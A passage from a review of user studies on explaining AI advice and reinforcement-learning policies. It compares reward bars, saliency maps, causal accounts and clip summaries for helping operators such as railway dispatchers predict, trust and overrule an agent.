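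Error recovery was 16.2% with the language model's explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The overall difference among the four groups with AI support was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Accuracy was 24.6% for students working alone. With AI support, it was between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly among the kinds of support.

The first version of the paper, by Cohen, Feng and Bloch, drew a much stronger conclusion from this work. It described a "persuasion paradox" in which fluent explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from errors. It also reported that showing probabilities, or automatically accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was high enough, significantly improved accuracy and error recovery.

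The August 2026 revision withdraws those claims. It reports the advantage of probabilities only for this sample. It treats the automatic rule only as a benchmark, because the researchers calculated the rule's score from answers the probability group had already given. It concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so the revision doesn't show that the explanations were harmless.

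In the third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. Here the language model's explanations clearly helped:

| Support | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
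| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations followed the AI's right answers more often and its wrong answers less often, so the explanations did more than persuade them to agree. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and they were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on error recovery is less clear, because the paper prints the same test statistic (H = 22.30) for recovery and accuracy, and one of the two may be a copying mistake.

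Text may be easier to check against a verbal argument than against a pattern of shapes. But the LSAT experiment also used a newer language model, so the comparison can't show whether the task or the model caused the difference.

### Advice and updates from reinforcement-learning policies

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how explanations affect people who receive advice from a learned policy. In the study's game, a taxi driver moves around a grid looking for passengers. A neural network predicts demand, and a reinforcement-learning policy uses the prediction to recommend the next move.

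The 28 participants played twelve moves with each of two kinds of explanation, in varying order. One was a set of five saliency maps. The other, designed by the researchers, combined a single map of supply and demand, with arrows showing what the policy would do in every square, and a short list of the factors behind the prediction. With the new design, people took 39 seconds per move instead of 53 (p = 0.007) and rated the explanations higher on all seven questions, including one on whether they showed how trustworthy the agent was. They also earned 98 points instead of 90, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

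Every participant played with an explanation, so the experiment compares a compact display with a cluttered one. Speed, satisfaction and points also don't show whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, since a driver who obeyed every arrow would have been fast and perhaps satisfied.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, came closer to measuring calibrated trust. They asked whether people can tell if an update has made a policy better or worse, a question a railway would face whenever a supplier retrains its agent. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then searched a set of policies trained in advance by reinforcement learning and picked the one that best matched the corrections. This happened five times, and the new policy was sometimes worse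 than the old one.

A control group learned only that the agent had changed, and had to accept every update. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw both policies on the board where its members had made their corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored better on average across 18 boards. When the update was harmful, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, accepting most of the harmful updates. They had watched the agent improve on the one board where they had helped it, which was weak evidence of how it would perform on the others. The two groups were about equally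 satisfied with what they saw (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7).

At the end, participants could play a round for a cash bonus or let their agent play it. In the group that saw the largest differences, people who let their agent play had better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006). No other group showed this pattern. People with calibrated trust should delegate more often to better agents, and a trust questionnaire would not have measured this directly. There is weaker evidence that this group delegated more often overall. It did so more often than the random-board group in a one-sided test (p = 0.02), but not significantly more often than the other two groups.

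A weakness of the method is that a policy that is slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one would look bad on the board with the largest difference. That board is useful for finding dangerous failures, but a buyer also needs to know the policy's average performance.

### Using these measures with a policy

Only the taxi and grid experiments involved reinforcement-learning policies. The hotel and drone systems were classifiers, and the puzzles and logic questions used language models and an image network. Those studies are useful here mainly for their method of scoring right and wrong advice separately, and their effect sizes may not apply to reinforcement-learning policies. Whether a drone alert was right did not depend on the participant's decision about the previous one, and no participant faced the kind of deadline an operator has when a train is approaching a signal.

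To calculate RAIR and RSR for a railway agent, researchers must first determine which advice was right. They can save the simulator's state at each decision, simulate every available action many times from that state, and count the advice as right if it leads to the least delay on average. They should leave out near ties, since a hold that saves ten seconds is neither good nor bad advice. Each case should start from its saved state, because otherwise an override in one case will change the traffic in the next.

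The result depends on who controls the trains in the rest of the simulation. A hold may be the best action if the agent makes all the later decisions, but a poor one if the dispatcher will override the next two. Researchers should run the simulations both ways and check whether the same advice is right in each case.

They can also test whether asking for a first judgement changes behaviour, by having dispatchers give one in a random half of the scenarios and see the advice immediately in the other half. Dispatchers should follow wrong advice about as often in both halves. If they follow it much more often when they see it immediately, the experiment's RSR will overstate how well they resist bad advice on a normal shift.

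## What experiments find when a policy is explained

Most experiments on learned policies test whether people can describe the policy, work out which outcomes it prioritizes or predict its next action. They don't measure how much people rely on it. The explanations are mainly reward bars, saliency maps, causal accounts and selected example clips.

### How reward bars work

A reward usually mixes several things that the designers care about. Reward decomposition keeps them separate. The designers divide the reward into types, and the agent learns one Q-value for each type c. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

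Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a second train is following the passenger train towards the junction, and the reward covers delay to each train and energy use. With invented figures, all converted to minutes of delay, the bars for two of the actions might be:

| Reward type | Stop | Deviate | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to this train | −4.0 | −7.0 | +3.0 |
| Delay to the train behind | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
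| Energy | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | **−7.0** | **−7.2** | **+0.2** |

The totals for the two options are nearly equal, but the bars show a large trade-off between the trains. Stopping saves this train three minutes and delays the train behind it by two and a half. A dispatcher who sees this and knows that the second train is full of people going to an airport has a reason to prefer the diversion.

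Reward bars always match the agent's decision, because the agent picks the action with the highest sum. Most other explanations are calculated separately after training and may not reflect how the agent made its decision. However, engineers have to build in the decomposition before training, and the reward has to divide into types that are meaningful to the reader. Dividing the reward need not make the agent perform worse. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained two agents in a driving simulator, one with a divided reward and one without, and both earned about the same reward.

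The bars also don't show which parts of the situation led to each value. The dispatcher can see that stopping would delay another train, but not why the agent estimates 2.5 minutes.

### How saliency maps work

Saulières sorts saliency methods for learned policies into three groups. Some use gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to each input. Some read the attention weights that certain networks contain. Others use perturbation, which means they change one feature of the state, run the network again on the new state, and measure how much the output changes.

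saliency = |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

In the original junction, stopping was worth −4 and carrying on −9. If researchers delete the late freight train from the input, the value of carrying on rises to 0. The value of stopping stays at −4, because the passengers would still wait four minutes. The freight train therefore has a saliency of 9 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. A map drawn only for the chosen action, stopping, would leave the freight train dark, although that train is the reason for the stop. The formula also discards the sign, so a bright patch doesn't show whether the feature made the action more or less attractive.

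*Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced SARFA, a perturbation method designed to make saliency maps more focused by highlighting features that are relevant to the chosen action and affect it in particular. The paper reports that people found SARFA's maps of chess positions more interpretable than those of earlier methods. However, SARFA's maps came last when Towers and colleagues tested goal identification in Ms. Pac-Man. The tasks are different, so both results may be right, but SARFA's success in chess did not carry over to Ms. Pac-Man.

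*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports the best early result for saliency. The researchers trained a normal agent to play Breakout, a game about hitting a ball at a wall of bricks, and a second agent that learned to depend on "hint pixels", a few green dots on the screen. People watched both agents play, then watched the same videos with saliency maps. Before seeing the maps, 68% thought the second agent mainly used the ball. Afterwards, 68% said it used the hint pixels, and 58% judged the normal agent's strategy more robust.

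Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so some of the change may come from watching twice, but that alone is unlikely to explain why so many people noticed the dots. As in the Space Invaders experiment, the researchers had chosen a fault that their explanation was well suited to reveal. The maps were less useful for the normal agent, which tracked the ball, the paddle and the bricks. The share of people who named the ball as its main source of information fell from 42% to 32%.

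Other evidence from this period is thinner. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match maps of whole objects to clips from a Pac-Man game. This shows that they recognised the scene in the map, which is easier than learning the policy from it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that researchers were using saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour although nobody had properly evaluated them for this purpose. It recommends testing what people infer from a map by intervening in the simulation. For example, if people infer from a map that an agent stops because of a freight train, researchers can remove the train and see whether the agent still stops.

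### Bars and maps in the same experiment

Anderson and colleagues compared reward bars and saliency maps, separately and together, with plain observation. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course, 97 of whom had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers built a simple game in which the agent had to attack one of the four quarters of a map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to its allies or itself.

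All four groups saw the map, the score and what the agent did at 14 decision points. The control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw reward bars for six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort. A third also saw saliency maps, which the researchers made by changing meaningful properties, such as removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. The fourth saw both the reward bars and the saliency maps.

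At each decision point, people predicted the agent's target before they saw its action and the explanation, so correct predictions had to draw on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation did so on its own. It would be easy to conclude that people need both, but the study's statistics also fit a simpler account, in which each explanation helps a little and the benefits add up. Converted to standard deviations, they are roughly:

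| Comparison | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 0.31 | 0.086 |
| Both explanations against neither | 0.74 | 0.005 |

The two separate benefits add up to 0.77, close to the 0.74 for both together. With about 31 people per group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was 0.71 or more. It could detect the combined benefit but would often miss either separate one. These figures may overstate the experiment's precision, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations to laboratory sessions instead of individuals, and people in the same session may resemble one another.

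Participants also learned different things from different explanations. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. If the maps made no difference, at least ten of the 15 would still have seen them about 15% of the time.

The agent's value estimates had a flaw that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. The agent predicted large penalties for attacking its allies, even when it chose to attack an enemy. During training it had made random moves to explore the game, and some of these hit allies. The training method, SARSA, learns the value of the policy including its random moves. After training, the random moves stopped, but the estimates still included the penalties.

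Only eight people in the study pointed out this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, that would happen in about one in 256 studies, but the researchers chose this flaw afterwards as one of the interesting differences among 18 coded concepts. People could hardly have found it by watching the agent, which never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no alternative. However, more than 50 other people saw the bars and didn't mention the flaw.

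### When the same explanations made prediction harder

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions in this experiment. Prediction accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved during the session.

At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, which left little for an explanation to add. Every group struggled to predict some counter-intuitive moves, including two in which the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. In one of these, everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health decided that move, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much it mattered.

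Reward bars seemed more useful when the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of a tank that was threatening an ally. 77% of people answered this question wrong, but most of those who got it right had seen bars. One of them reasoned that destroying a fort was worth more points than destroying a tank.

At three decision points, people with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. At one of these points, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the enemy's health and whether each object was a friend, and picked the wrong target.

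People with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. At every decision point, seeing both explanations added more time, relative to the control group, than the sum of what each added alone. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions. A dispatcher with 30 seconds would have to ignore most of the display or act before finishing it.

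Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations cancels out the effects. That is plausible, but three of the 14 decision points could favour the control group by chance, and the researchers interpreted these patterns after seeing the results. The patterns are still a good reason to test explanations on demand, which the researchers suggest for people who find a decision hard.

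### Causal accounts

Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain, and a causal account tries to show how its action will bring this about. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built such accounts in three steps:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. At the junction, an arrow labelled "stop" might lead to "single track free", and further arrows to "freight train clears" and "total delay".
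2. While the agent trains, a program uses its recorded experience to estimate the size of each effect.
3. To answer "Why did it stop?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the immediate effect and the last step before the reward, and leaves out the middle of a long chain. To answer "Why didn't it carry on?", it compares the chains for both actions and reports where they differ.

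They tested the method with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The 120 participants, recruited online, saw five short clips of an agent playing. Three of the four groups of 30 could also ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know":

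| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph and text | 10.90 |
| The same with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched had learned very little they could use. People given the simpler causal account scored higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). The data are consistent with a benefit of 0.5 to 4.3 points over no explanation. Neither the more detailed version nor the list of variables differed significantly from no explanation.

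Madumal and colleagues found no significant effect on trust. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that this agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If the agent was not trustworthy, unchanged trust would be the right response.

The causal graph behind the explanations models how the game works and only approximates how the agent chooses. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, acknowledges that such explanations show what makes an action sensible rather than what led the agent to choose it. These reasons often coincide when the agent plays well, but a dispatcher who has to catch an agent's mistakes needs to know when they differ.

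### Explaining what an action makes possible

The researchers therefore changed the method. They first collected 240 explanations that 30 people had written about an agent's behaviour, and found that people often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. Stopping the passenger train, for example, lets the dispatcher route the freight train through. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

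The new explanations name the later action, called distal. A recurrent neural network, which is suited to sequences, predicts this action from the agent's recent moves. The reasons for the current action come from a small decision tree trained to copy the policy, so they now describe the policy as well as the game. The tree simplifies the policy, and it predicted the agent's action 97% of the time in StarCraft II but only 68% of the time in a simulation of a two-legged walker.

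Ninety people tried three scenarios, one without explanations, one with the older causal explanations and one with distal explanations. In two scenarios they predicted the agent's next action. In the third they built structures together with the agent and chose their own next action. Their accuracy was:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an opponent | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
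| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper prints both figures for causal explanations in the fighting scenario.)

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios. They beat causal explanations only in the shared task, by 31 percentage points. That is encouraging for people who have to coordinate with an agent, although the test favoured distal explanations. Participants had to choose the action that best supported the agent, and they had already learned from the distal explanations which actions make others possible.

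The older causal explanations did less well than before. In the fighting scenario, they did significantly better than no explanation when the researchers counted every answer as independent (p = 0.019), but not when they compared people's scores (p = 0.056). Each person gave four answers per scenario, so comparing people's scores is safer, and that comparison showed no significant benefit from causal explanations in any scenario. Average scores were still higher with causal explanations than with no explanation in every scenario, so there may be a modest benefit that the study, with 30 people per condition, was too small to confirm.

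### Selected clips with maps or bars

An explanation of one decision doesn't help people choose which decisions to look at. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, selects moments from recordings of an agent and shows them as a summary of its policy. It ranks each state by how much the choice of action matters:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

At the junction, the importance is −4 − (−9) = 5. But if the line is clear, carrying on is worth 0 and a pointless diversion −7, so the importance is 7. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore rank the clear line above the junction, even though any dispatcher could have predicted that the agent would carry on. The formula finds moments when a bad choice would be much worse than the best one, but people don't always learn something from seeing them. Designers can also use the gap between the best and second-best actions, and a variant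 of the algorithm avoids clips that look alike.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined summaries of this kind with saliency maps. Septon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, report that the maps added little. People found it hard to infer from a bright region of a map how the agent would act, and harder still when the image was moving.

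Septon and colleagues therefore replaced the maps with reward bars and the videos with still images. They ran one experiment with a simulated motorway (127 people after screening) and another with Ms. Pac-Man (159). The agents in each experiment had different priorities. For example, the agent they named Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants saw two reward types at a time and said which the agent valued more, or that it valued both equally.

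Half of the participants saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS and half saw moments drawn at random. Within each half, some also saw reward bars. Participants who saw random moments without bars were close to simply watching the agent, though they saw only eight short clips per agent in the motorway task and five in Ms. Pac-Man.

Bars improved people's answers in both experiments, with either selection of moments. HIGHLIGHTS without bars beat random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars brought no significant benefit overall, although it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the Fast and Furious agent's preference between speed and lane changes, the share of correct answers was:

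| | Random moments | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without bars | 18% | 26% |
| With bars | 44% | 55% |

People without bars did no better than guessing among the three answers, which would be right a third of the time. But even with both HIGHLIGHTS and bars, just 31% of people recognised that one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills.

Septon and colleagues admit that the bars may have suited the task too well, because participants had to judge which reward mattered more to the agent and the bars displayed the rewards side by side. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of the bars, since people with bars saw still images and people without them saw videos. The still images probably put the bars at a disadvantage because they show less of the agent's behaviour, but still images are also easier to study.

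People didn't notice how much better they were doing. On the motorway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every group. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who saw only random clips were the least satisfied, but people shown bars were no more satisfied than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS, despite clearly outscoring them.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Many railway problems involve several agents, one for each train, and describing each agent separately can't explain what happens. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) addresses this with a diagram of tasks and the agents that complete them. An arrow means that one task comes before another, and tasks with no path between them can happen in either order. The method also answers questions in words, using "must" for conditions that always hold and "may" for those whose order is uncertain. For example,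 a dispatcher might read that the freight train must clear the single track before the passenger train enters, and that the train behind may need to stop.

Twenty people tested the diagrams and 21 tested the written answers. With the diagrams, people answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate flowchart for each agent. People also did better with the written answers than with the older method on all three types of question. But the older method explained each agent separately and left out how they cooperated, so it lacked some of the information people needed to answer. Participants also learned their scores before they rated the explanations, so they may have given higher ratings to the method they scored better with.

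CausalXRL (2026) learns its causal graph from recordings, so experts have to choose the features but don't have to draw the arrows between them. For each pair of features, such as the numbers of barracks and soldiers, it estimates how a change in one affects the other while the remaining features stay the same. It draws an arrow if almost all of these estimates have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues say that the graph describes the policy's behaviour in the recordings and does not recover the network's reasoning.

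In a test with eight experienced players, there were eight correct answers with the graph and four without it. If each player answered one question each way, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Four differences would all point the same way by chance one time in eight, so this is weaker evidence than it may appear. The comparison group also had explanations, in the form of SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. One player found a loop in the graph confusing until the experimenter explained that it represented a trade-off between two types of unit.

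The decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man in Qian and colleagues' *ReShap* (2026) uses 16 unnamed features that a neural network extracts from the screen. A typical branch tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. People can follow the tree by comparing numbers, but they can't connect the result to a ghost or a pill. The 50 participants also rated their trust in the tree, but the study had no comparison group, so the ratings can't show whether seeing the tree changed that trust.

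### How often explanations beat watching

The main experiments compare as follows. Each one tested knowledge of the policy with questions that had right answers or a scoring rubric.

| Study | Design and sample | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | Same people, fixed order | Videos without, then with saliency maps | Finding what the agent relied on | Better with maps for the faulty agent |
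| Anderson and colleagues | Four groups, 124 people | Bars, maps, both, neither | Describing the policy; prediction | Both beat neither on description; prediction varied |
| Madumal and colleagues | Four groups, 120 people | Two causal accounts, list of variables, none | Prediction | Simpler causal account beat none |
| *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* | Mixed design, 90 people | Distal, causal, none | Prediction; own next action | Distal beat none in three of three scenarios |
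| Septon and colleagues, motorway | Four groups, 127 people | Bars, HIGHLIGHTS, both, random clips | Ranking the agent's priorities | Bars helped; HIGHLIGHTS alone did not |
| Septon and colleagues, Ms. Pac-Man | Four groups, 159 people | As above | As above | Bars and HIGHLIGHTS both helped |
| *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* | Everyone used both methods, 20 and 21 people | New explanation, older explanation | Questions about tasks and their order | New method better |
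| Zhang and colleagues | Crossover, 8 people | Causal graph, SHAP values with past states | Prediction | 8 of 8 against 4 of 8 |
| Qian and colleagues | One group, 50 people | None | Following the tree | No comparison |

Five of these experiments had a separate condition in which people watched without an explanation, if Septon and colleagues' random clips count as watching. Together they made 18 comparisons between an explanation and plain observation, leaving out Anderson and colleagues' predictions, which they analysed one situation at a time. The explanation was significantly better in ten of the 18:

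- In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, one of three.
- In Madumal and colleagues' experiment, one of three.
- With distal and causal explanations, three of six, counting people instead of answers.
- In Septon and colleagues' two experiments, five of six.

Ten of the 18 comparisons favoured explanations, whereas only about one would have done so by chance if explanations never helped. So some explanations teach people things about a policy that they don't learn from watching it briefly. It is much less certain that any given explanation will help, since the other eight comparisons found no significant difference.

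These gains were in how well people described policies, ranked the policies' priorities and predicted their actions. None of the five experiments required people to stop an agent that was making a mistake. The shared building task came closest to real work with an agent, and it produced the largest gain. But in the Overcooked experiment, where people also worked alongside an agent, showing them its decision tree had no measurable benefit.

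The size of the gains is uncertain. A study with 30 people per group will usually miss a benefit of half a standard deviation. When it does detect one, the estimate is likely to be too high, because the result reaches significance only if the sample happens to show a larger benefit. Participants also watched each agent for only minutes, whereas an operator who has worked with an agent for months may already know much of what an explanation would teach.

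Researchers who test their own methods also choose the game, the questions and the competing explanation. This need not be dishonest, since it is natural to pick tasks that show what the method is for, as the multi-agent researchers did when they asked about cooperation. SARFA's results in chess and Ms. Pac-Man show that little may carry over to a task someone else chose.

Reward bars have the best record by this standard, because two separate teams found a benefit using different games and tests. Septon and colleagues reported that the bars, which other researchers had invented, worked better than HIGHLIGHTS, which one of their own team, Ofra Amir, had helped invent. The benefit may depend on dividing the reward into types with familiar names. Towers and colleagues showed people expected rewards that were not divided by type, and this did little to help them identify an agent's goal.

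## Explanations that fit human reasoning and explanations that expose internals

The familiar labels on reward bars may help because of cognitive fit, which is how closely an explanation matches the concepts and steps its reader already uses for the task. The term comes from Iris Vessey, an information-systems researcher who argued in 1991 that neither graphs nor tables are better in general, because people solve problems best when the display suits the mental work the problem requires. (Designers can also fit the advice itself to the operator, for instance by matching it to a controller's own style, but that is a separate question.)

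If fit with human reasoning matters most, designers should explain a policy in the operator's terms even when the network computes its choice differently. The opposing view is that operators need to see what the network does, because a familiar-sounding reason may be false.

### Three kinds of transparency

In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) sort the information a system can show its operators into three kinds. Operational transparency covers what a decision means for the task. Domain transparency covers the physical limits and rules that constrain both people and machines. Engineering transparency covers how the algorithm reached the decision.

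Their example is a program that steers drones near an airport. When a drone's path would bring it too close to a landing aircraft, which controllers call a conflict, the program finds the drone a new path. The table gives an example of each kind of information, with a counterpart for the agent at the railway junction:

| Transparency | Drone and landing aircraft | Passenger train and freight train |
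|---|---|---|
| Operational | The new path, and where and when the drone will pass closest to the aircraft | A four-minute hold, after which the single track will be free |
| Domain | The minimum distance between aircraft, and the area the drone can reach on its battery | The single track can take only one train at a time |
| Engineering | The other paths the program searched, and the cost it gave each | The Q-values of the three actions, and the inputs that affect them most |

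Operational information usually fits an operator's reasoning better than engineering information, but not always. Reward bars count as engineering information under this scheme because they show the values the agent compares, yet they can use everyday words such as "delay". A long table of predicted distances is operational information but may still be hard to use.

### What controllers and drone experts asked for

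Zou and Borst surveyed 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts, such as pilots and engineers. They rated how useful 20 items of information would be for supervising the program in three imagined situations near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. In the simple situation, one medical drone had to cross the path of a landing aircraft. In the complex one, many drones had to cross. In the third, the automation failed and the program found no path. Participants first rated written descriptions of the information. They then rated pictures of possible displays, but only for the simple and complex situations.

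Both groups rated operational information significantly higher than engineering information (p < 0.01). The effect sizes were about 0.9, where 1 means that everyone with a preference preferred the same type. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers counted the domain items in both averages. One controller wrote, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful", and more than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings.

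The paper concludes that operators want more engineering information when automation fails, but the ratings support this only weakly. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher in the failure situation than in the complex one, but not significantly higher than in the simple one. The drone experts' ratings of the written descriptions showed no significant differences. With 12 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate change.

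The failure in the survey was also easy to notice, because an operator can see that the program found no path and ask for details. A dispatcher gets no such sign that the data feed at the junction is slow. Zou and Borst suggest providing engineering information on demand, but a dispatcher who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to ask for it.

Participants also sorted the 20 items into their own groups, which largely matched the taxonomy. The main exception was the program's goals, which Zou and Borst class as operational but participants grouped with the costs and the search process.

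Nobody in the survey used the displays, so the results show what operators expect to find useful, which may differ from what would help them catch a mistake. The program was also a conventional path planner rather than a learned policy.

### Why fit should help

The argument for explanations that fit human reasoning draws on research into how people explain things to one another. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people ask contrastive questions, wanting to know why one thing happened instead of another. They don't expect a complete list of causes and usually settle for one or two.

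A dispatcher who asks why the agent held the train may want to know why it didn't let the train continue, and the answer is the late freight train. If she wants to know why the agent didn't reroute the train, the answer is that the other route adds seven minutes and the hold adds only four. A saliency map for the hold is the same for both questions.

Miller also argues that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. "A freight train is coming" is a more satisfying answer than "the trains would block each other six times in ten", although a dispatcher deciding whether to overrule the hold may also need the probability. He adds that explanations are social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. For example, a dispatcher who can see the late freight train on her display learns little from a message about it.

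These findings describe the explanations people ask for and accept in everyday life. They don't show that such explanations give people an accurate mental model, and Miller notes that people select causes in biased ways.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders in the 1980s, found that experienced commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of a response that usually works and imagined carrying it out to check for problems. An experienced dispatcher may also see "late freight before a single track" as one pattern. An explanation that names the pattern lets her use what she knows about such cases, while a list of input values requires her to work out the pattern herself. But if the agent is holding the train for some other reason, naming the familiar pattern will lead her to rely on the wrong experience.

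### Predicting algorithms that match a familiar concept

The largest experiment on whether familiar concepts make an algorithm predictable gave participants no explanations. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms that rank social-media posts. Participants first saw a feed with the posts their algorithm ranked highest and lowest. They then predicted which post in each of several new pairs the algorithm would rank higher, first as practice with feedback and then without feedback.

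The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

- Its concept is available, meaning that it comes readily to mind. The number of likes does, but the proportion of commas doesn't.
- The concept is compact, so people can hold it in mind as a single idea.
- The algorithm is aligned with its users, which here means that it applies the concept as they would.

Accuracy averaged 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the 20 that failed at least one. Guessing would give 50%, so on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect prediction scores 100%, the averages are 70% and 8%. Even the hardest of the five to predict had higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest of the 20 (61.6%).

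The complexity of the computation mattered much less. People could predict a deep-learning model that ranked posts by toxicity and a language model that ranked them by writing quality. They did poorly with an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone thought of pronouns.

Although 1,250 people took part, the comparison rests on 25 algorithms. The statistical analysis has no term for differences between algorithms, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. The result is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the three conditions made no difference, the five algorithms that met them would rank as the top five about once in 53,000 experiments.

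The choice of algorithms is a bigger concern, because the researchers picked clear cases and some of the algorithms that failed the conditions were contrived. One ranked posts by writing quality or its reverse, depending on how many likes they had. Five others had random noise added, so nobody could have predicted them perfectly.

People could also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Likes, retweets, replies and views put the posts in the same order, so someone who thought the algorithm counted retweets could predict the likes algorithm perfectly. That person would be wrong only on a post with many retweets and few likes, much like the dispatcher who thinks the agent favours freight.

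The experiment suggests that training a railway policy to behave in familiar ways may improve predictability more than explaining an unfamiliar one. An explanation should help most when the policy follows a simple concept that people are unlikely to think of, like the pronoun count. If a policy weighs dozens of unrelated factors, an explanation can reduce it to one idea only by leaving most of them out. Popowski and colleagues tested neither possibility. Their algorithms also ranked posts, a task in which one choice doesn't change the next situation, whereas on a railway it does.

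### Rules, weights and the effort of reading them

Whether an explanation fits also depends on what the reader has to do with it. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of summarising neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms from six attributes. The rules were a decision tree. With weights, people multiplied each attribute by its weight and added up the results, and the sign of the total gave the answer.

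The 340 participants saw rules, weights or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, and in another 40 they changed one attribute to try to make the network switch its answer. The explanation was on the screen for some cases, and for the others people had to remember it. Neither format was better throughout:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation shown | 78.7% | 65.6% |
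| Predict the answer for wines, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Make the network switch its answer for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Hiding the rules reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points for mushrooms and 11 for wines, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. A decision tree might therefore help dispatchers more if they can consult it during a shift than if they study it in training and have to remember it.

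To explain such results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of how people read explanations. They first asked 24 students to think aloud and identified seven strategies, such as following the tree from the top, multiplying out the weights, and just noting which attributes push towards which answer.

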